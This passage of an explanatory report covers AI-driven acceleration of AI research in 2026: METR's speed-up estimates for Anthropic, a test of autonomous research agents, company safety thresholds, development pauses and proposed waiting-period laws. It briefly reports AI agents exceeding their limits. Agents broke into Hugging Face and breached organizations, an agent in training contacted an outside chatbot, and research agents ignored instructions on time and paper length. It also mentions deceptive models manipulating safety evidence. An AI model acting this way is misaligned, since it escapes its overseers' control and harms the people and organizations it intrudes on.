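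The result also depends on how one analyses the scores. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

METR warns that its baseline, progress from 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would make any return to normal look like an acceleration. If the normal pace was a quarter faster than this baseline, the 1.9 falls to about 1.5. Because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, it may also exaggerate how much the models have improved at other work.

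METR's staff did not fully agree among themselves, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Because so much of the evidence is missing, readers have to trust the staff's judgement more than usual. The staff had not expected to find a large acceleration, so they are less likely to have read one into ambiguous data.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. This is plausible, but outsiders would most need to see the same evidence that would most help competitors.

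### Twelve times as productive

In informal polls in October, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 had been about half that. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

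A 12-fold gain could be consistent with a doubled pace. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, as in an earlier example, making everyone 12 times as productive raises the total about 2.3-fold. But a fourfold gain would raise it 1.6-fold, which is also within METR's range, so the company's overall pace is little help in determining which figure is right.

METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier survey of this kind in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. It objected to the sample size, the wording and the coarse questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

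### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged (added to its shared programs) in May 2026. The eightfold rise in merged code mentioned earlier compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) used that rise to estimate researchers' productivity, assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. That assumption is doubtful, since Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools increased the amount of code far more than the number of finished releases.

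In September, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't measure how much Claude sped up the research. If Claude took over 26% of the work completely and people spent the time saved on the rest, output would rise by about 35%. The increase could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

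The company's public statements about its overall pace were more cautious than METR's conclusion. Its August risk report stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. An estimate so close to two, and so uncertain, hardly supports a firm claim that the true figure is above or below two.

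A separate review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the early warning threshold in its safety policy. In September, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. McCandlish wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

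### Two research questions for agents working alone

METR's assessment concerns people working with AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what agents can do without people. They gave the agents questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as if they were reviewing it for the conference.

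Kirgis and colleagues designed this test because the usual ones have serious weaknesses. Benchmarks need a score that a computer can calculate, which excludes questions where part of the difficulty is deciding what would count as an answer. Anonymous peer review can handle such questions but is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second review would reject about half the accepted papers. A developer could also submit many AI-written papers and mention only those that were accepted.

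One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to models that make predictions from tables has changed in character. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, including a one-day extension. It had $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credit for rented processors, its own computer and web access. It could start additional agents to help and send drafts to several AI reviewers.

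The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got a 2 and the one on changing data got a 1.

The agents did all the engineering without human help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Some of this work impressed the researchers, who also found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas.

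The agents ran into trouble when they tested those ideas, giving up promising hypotheses after small experiments on artificial or hand-picked data. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that the model's internal workings offered no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

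The AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human reviewers, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started again with a new approach, although both ended with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They also ignored instructions about exploration time and paper length. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

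Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own software. This agent found a real dataset to work with but otherwise failed in much the same way. It managed its budget no better, spending the $3,000 in just over two days, before it had properly tested its best candidate.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own solutions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement will happen soon, which could have influenced how they designed the test and read the results. They also required a paper at the end, so an agent that found nothing had little choice but to report a negative result. These are good reasons not to generalize far, but they hardly explain why agents with money and days left kept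 revising papers that their own reviewers rejected.

The original authors had helped to set the computing budget for a single question from each paper, and they objected mainly to the choice of experiments, not the number. This weighs against the concern that six days was unfairly short compared with the months they had worked. Still, more computing within each step helped. In trial runs with the model's extended reasoning switched off, the papers were so poor that Kirgis and colleagues did not send them to the authors.

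If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use them as evaluators and train later agents to satisfy them. The agent's own reviewer never accepted a draft in about 15 rounds of revision. But since both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewer recognized bad research or rejected everything.

### How research can speed up while agents fail alone

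Anthropic's researchers do not need an agent that can run a whole project. They can choose the question, decide when an approach has failed and leave the code and experiments to AI, which Opus 4.8 handled well in Kirgis and colleagues' test. Suppose that engineering takes 60% of a researcher's time and AI makes it six times as fast. By the same formula as for the programmer who writes and checks code, output rises by a factor of:

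1 / (0.4 + 0.6/6) = 2

The percentages are invented, but they show how a company could double its pace without AI that can judge what is worth investigating. Even if engineering took no time, output would rise only 2.5-fold.

The two studies also measure different things. METR's index covers well-specified tasks, and raising a model's score on them is also a task with a clear score. Agents do well at such work and have beaten human experts at training small language models quickly. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the companies knows how much frontier progress needs open-ended research. If a company can get most of its gains by trying many variations and keeping whatever scores best, the agents' poor judgement may not slow it much.

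Newer models may also have better judgement. Opus 4.8 was not Anthropic's strongest model, and Kirgis and colleagues could not use Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its ability to do frontier AI research. The unreleased models in METR's data are newer still. Repeating the test with those models would show whether the weakness persists.

The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's figures on the share of research that Claude leads and projected nearly full automation by the end of 2027, according to thezvi. But companies will probably hand over the easiest work first. If what remains is mostly choosing questions and recognizing dead ends, the share could rise quickly and then stall.

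### Why a doubled pace can come from a weak loop

A self-sustaining loop would keep accelerating even if a company stopped adding staff and chips. METR's finding that training compute had not grown faster than before does not establish such a loop, because compute could still have been growing.

A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace. Cunningham and colleagues' condition, described earlier, is that three numbers multiplied together must exceed 1. Let s be their product, the strength of the loop. A 1% gain in efficiency from ordinary research then leads to a further gain of s%, because better AI helps with the research. That gain leads to another of s² %, and so on. If s is below 1, the total is:

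1 + s + s² + s³ + … = 1 / (1 − s)

With staff and chips growing steadily, the pace of progress settles at 1/(1 − s) times what it would be without the loop. An s of 0.5 is enough to double the pace. METR's lower figure of 1.3 corresponds to an s of 0.23, and its upper figure of 3 to 0.67. Cunningham and colleagues' rough data implied an s of about 0.56, which would make progress 2.3 times as fast, in fairly good agreement with METR's range.

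The loop could be stronger than this if much of the old pace came from larger training runs. If they supplied half of it and continued to supply the same amount, the half that came from better methods must have tripled for the total to double, and s would be 0.67.

The formula also applies only after the pace has settled, and it may not have settled yet. Suppose that research effort apart from AI's help triples every year, that λ and β are both 1, and that a loop with s = 1 began in October 2025. The pace would have tripled by October 2026, but its average over the year would be only about 1.8 times the old pace. That is close to the 1.9 that METR measured, even though such a loop would be just strong enough to sustain itself.

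The two cases differ in how the pace changed within the year. METR judged that the pace in October 2026 was about double the old one, close to the average for the whole year, which fits a weaker loop that has mostly settled. But METR would not have been surprised if it were about triple, and the public data cover too few models to rule that out. On the same assumptions, the weaker loop would continue at about twice the old pace in 2027, while the stronger one would reach nine times the old pace by October of that year.

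## Pauses, thresholds and laws on AI development in 2026

By December 2026, no law had slowed the use of AI to build AI. The slowdowns that happened were the companies' own decisions, mostly after security incidents. On 30 November, Anthropic announced one rule aimed directly at this use, a 14-day wait during which a new model that advances the state of the art may not help build more capable ones.

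### How two companies define dangerous acceleration

Anthropic and OpenAI both have safety policies with thresholds, which are levels of AI capability at which the company must take further precautions. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company can reach the threshold for AI research in two ways. One is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

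- AI capabilities improve twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and twice as fast as in the best extended period before AI helped much. It is enough if Anthropic expects this to happen.
- Automated research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, progress will probably speed up even more.

Progress at twice the speed achieves in one year what used to take two. If computing power and efficiency each tripled in an ordinary year, the combined gain would be ninefold, and a year at twice the speed would bring an 81-fold gain.

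The third condition excludes a loop that doubles the pace and then settles, as one with an s of 0.5 would in the earlier formula. Anthropic made a related point when it revised the threshold in July 2026. Suppose ideas had become so hard to find that progress without AI would have fallen to half its old pace, and AI restored the old pace. AI would have doubled the rate of progress, but Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the pace might stay constant.

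The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it cuts the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of the 2024 level for several months. The Critical threshold is much higher than Anthropic's. A company that had only doubled its pace, as METR thinks Anthropic has, would be far below OpenAI's Critical threshold.

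OpenAI has to protect a model rated High with strong security. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, although it may relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. A Critical rating need not mean a long halt. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra that rating for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026 and began releasing it to selected customers two days later. Only a small group of testers could use its full hacking abilities.

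### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 2025 was stricter. If a model passed a threshold, the company could deploy it only once the required safeguards were in place. One threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than the company would like.

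Two weeks later, the company replaced the policy. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent, but the rewrite also ended the unconditional pledge. Anthropic's stated reason was that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research and influence the rest.

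Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations:

- It is clearly ahead, with a model past the threshold (or about to be) and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- All competitors with such models can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

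Neither describes late 2026 well. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Anthropic could therefore hardly have clear evidence that it was alone. Since April the policy has also stated that the company may pause in any other circumstances, but it does not require the company to do so.

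Any single company can reasonably argue against pausing while its competitors continue. But every competitor can make the same argument, so all of them could justify continuing even if each would prefer that everyone stopped.

When Anthropic reaches the research threshold, the policy requires ambitious research on security, records of all critical AI development, systematic tests of how its models behave, better internal attempts to break its safeguards, and published reports that outsiders have reviewed. Anthropic recommends far more for the industry as a whole, including a strong argument that even state-backed thieves could not use a stolen model to cause a catastrophe, but it does not promise to meet that standard on its own.

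### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Anthropic had to describe its risks to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sold shares to the public in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of that description. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might recognize a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

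One day before that last filing, Anthropic had published documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, saying that the model had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* adds that there is no evidence so far that Anthropic has a system that can improve itself without people.

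Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, based on METR's findings, that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not done so by 15 July.

Acting on expectations makes sense because benchmark scores measure models whose development is already complete, so a company that waits for them will act late. METR had also warned, in its review of the February risk report, that Anthropic's reasoning overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's forecasts for future models, because the company removed them from METR's public report and has not said which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

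The declaration had little visible effect at first. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". It is unclear which duties now apply, because the requirement for a full outside review covers reports on a model that has itself crossed the threshold.

### What stopped, and for how long

The pauses of 2026 had little to do with these thresholds. The table draws on OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the Press Trust of India's account of the September pause, and Amodei's November essay. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and reinforcement learning is a later stage in which it practises tasks for rewards.

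| Company | What stopped | How long | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training | Claude models had breached three organizations during tests |
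| OpenAI, September | All other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | No end date announced | An agent in training had contacted an outside chatbot |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident; more time for security and alignment |

The Associated Press gave a different account of OpenAI's September pause, linking it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. In both accounts, OpenAI was responding to agents that had gone where they should not. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, so resuming depended on control of the agents rather than the speed of progress.

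These pauses must have slowed OpenAI's progress somewhat, but the loop continued elsewhere. Anthropic kept training new models into the autumn, at a pace that METR estimated had doubled.

Anthropic's November delay is different because no incident forced it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the company has used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 internal security problems and to move dozens of technical staff to safety work, with over 100 more to follow. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models, the most advanced kind. That protects the public from misuse but does not slow self-improvement, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Delaying a model's use inside the company does affect self-improvement, and Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*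 reports that Anthropic has also delayed the internal use of a model.

A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company would not slow down on its own, based on its filing. In his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to close the loop, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not. Six weeks is a modest exception to that plan, though Amodei calls it "very substantial" in so close a race. Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, although one morning's trading is weak evidence.

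### From a call to slow down to a speed limit

By June, Anthropic wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models now so that work on safety can keep up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, but President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, did not.

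In the September essay, Amodei asked companies to admit outside evaluators. He also asked democratic governments and industry to coordinate the pace of AI development, and the United States to seek an understanding with China on safety. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains that companies might need limited exemptions from antitrust law, which normally restricts agreements between competitors.

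*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into an outline for a law. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models and could block dangerous ones. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company. Companies could not use a much more capable model to help build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety research, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block models that passed set levels of capability without a matching improvement in safety, though Amodei has not proposed specific levels.

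Ord lists other possible limits: close monitoring, meaningful human control, a cap on how much capability may rise each month, compulsory pauses at certain levels of capability, and bans on some forms of self-improvement. A monthly cap would need an agreed measure of capability, and METR's widely varying estimates for Anthropic suggest that one would be hard to find. The generation times that Ord wants companies to report would be easier to establish, because they depend mainly on dates.

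OpenAI has called for safety cases before large training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to go ahead with. Judging the argument becomes harder as AI does more of the research behind it. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that deceptive models could by then have manipulated much of the evidence.

### What a waiting period would do

A wait sets a minimum time per generation, so by Ord's theorem it would keep growth finite at every date. This guarantee is weak because a 14-day wait still allows 26 rounds a year, which would raise AI's capability 67-million-fold if each round doubled it. A 90-day wait allows four rounds, or a 16-fold rise. Both figures assume that training takes no time, whereas it now takes months.

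How much a wait delays the next model depends on how much the new one would have helped. Researchers can go on using the old model in the meantime. If the new one makes research g times as fast, a wait of W days delays the next model by:

delay = W · (1 − 1/g)

| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
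| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule is therefore a small burden while each model is only a modest improvement, and the greatest burden when a new model would suddenly speed up research. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running out of control.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) reports a simulation in which compulsory approvals slowed the most capable agents most. Agents searched for useful discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another, and the more intelligent ones chose better hypotheses. In a purely digital setting, a highly intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one, but only 2.8 times as fast when ten of the 100 steps required approval.

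A fixed approval time reduces a faster agent's relative advantage. If one agent needs 90 days and another needs 10, the second is nine times as fast. If both must also wait 30 days for approval, the second is only three times as fast. This holds only if no agent can get around the approval, which is one reason Luuk thinks it is more important to restrict what AI systems can do and know than how intelligent they are.

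The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that self-improvement would reach a critical level after six more generations of Claude, which he considers optimistic. Six waits would add at most 84 days, and he wants development to stop, not slow down. Anthropic's own policy supports part of his complaint, because it gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment on a risk report, more than twice the length of the wait. The company calls the 14-day rule an experiment and a first small step.

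The rule also has gaps. It covers newly trained models, so it would not stop an existing model from rewriting the code around itself, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. It exempts safety research, but a method that makes a model more reliable can also make it a better researcher. Anthropic itself decides which models advance the frontier.

### What the law covers

None of the main laws on advanced AI limits how fast AI may improve AI, but some mention the subject. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act lists models that train other models as a possible large-scale risk. Companies whose models pose such risks must assess and reduce them. Under a voluntary code of practice from 2025, they should also consider whether a model can improve itself or automate AI research. But the Act largely exempts research on a model before the company puts it on the market.

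California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally, and to regularly send summaries of their assessments to the state. These requirements can cover an unreleased model that helps build its successor. But each company sets its own limits, and the law does not let officials order a company to wait. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports.

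President Trump signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is not law, but it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor could check whether a company follows its own rules on self-improvement, but none of these three measures requires a company to have such rules. The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks, but they did not agree on a limit.

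A stricter proposal before Congress, from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, would ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei rejects a general halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits.

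### Rivals and the problem of checking

The same worry about rivals applies to Amodei's own plan. He believes that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each new model doubled the speed of research, a 90-day wait would set a company back 45 days per round, and three rounds would use up most of a six-month lead. If each model sped up research by only 20%, the total delay over three rounds would be 45 days. Amodei would protect the lead with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote use of data centres.

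Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan for controlling AI includes no way to control the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the large companies to write the rules and keep newcomers out. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, so most start-ups would be exempt, but a start-up that caught up with the leaders would bear the full cost of complying.

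Supporters of a slowdown reply that training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips, which are hard to hide. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training. Inspectors could take these copies from a random sample of chips and compare them with the company's account of the training. If 1% of the chips were doing forbidden work, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

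Counting chips becomes less useful as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples every year, the same training run needs a 27th of the computing power after three years. This is a reason to limit capability, which Amodei prefers to capping computing power. Inspectors also cannot tell from a data centre's size whether a model is doing safety research or helping to build its successor.

Checking that a company observes a waiting period would require seeing how it uses its models from day to day. Anthropic plans to keep complete records of its AI development, which outside evaluators could read. Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Michael Sellitto, who heads the company's Asia-Pacific policy work, compares such evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. He accepts that a legally required waiting period would need some method of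 verification.

METR's assessment suggests that outsiders with good access can at least measure the pace. It took about 11 weeks, which would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 14-day one. It also depended on Anthropic's permission. A law could give evaluators access without the company's permission, but American law would not get them into a Chinese laboratory. Amodei acknowledges that any agreement with an authoritarian government must account for the possibility of secret cheating. The temptation to cheat would be stronger than under the ban on heritable genome editing, because a laboratory that ignored a 90-day wait could benefit within weeks, while someone who violated the genome editing ban would wait decades for a cleverer scientist.
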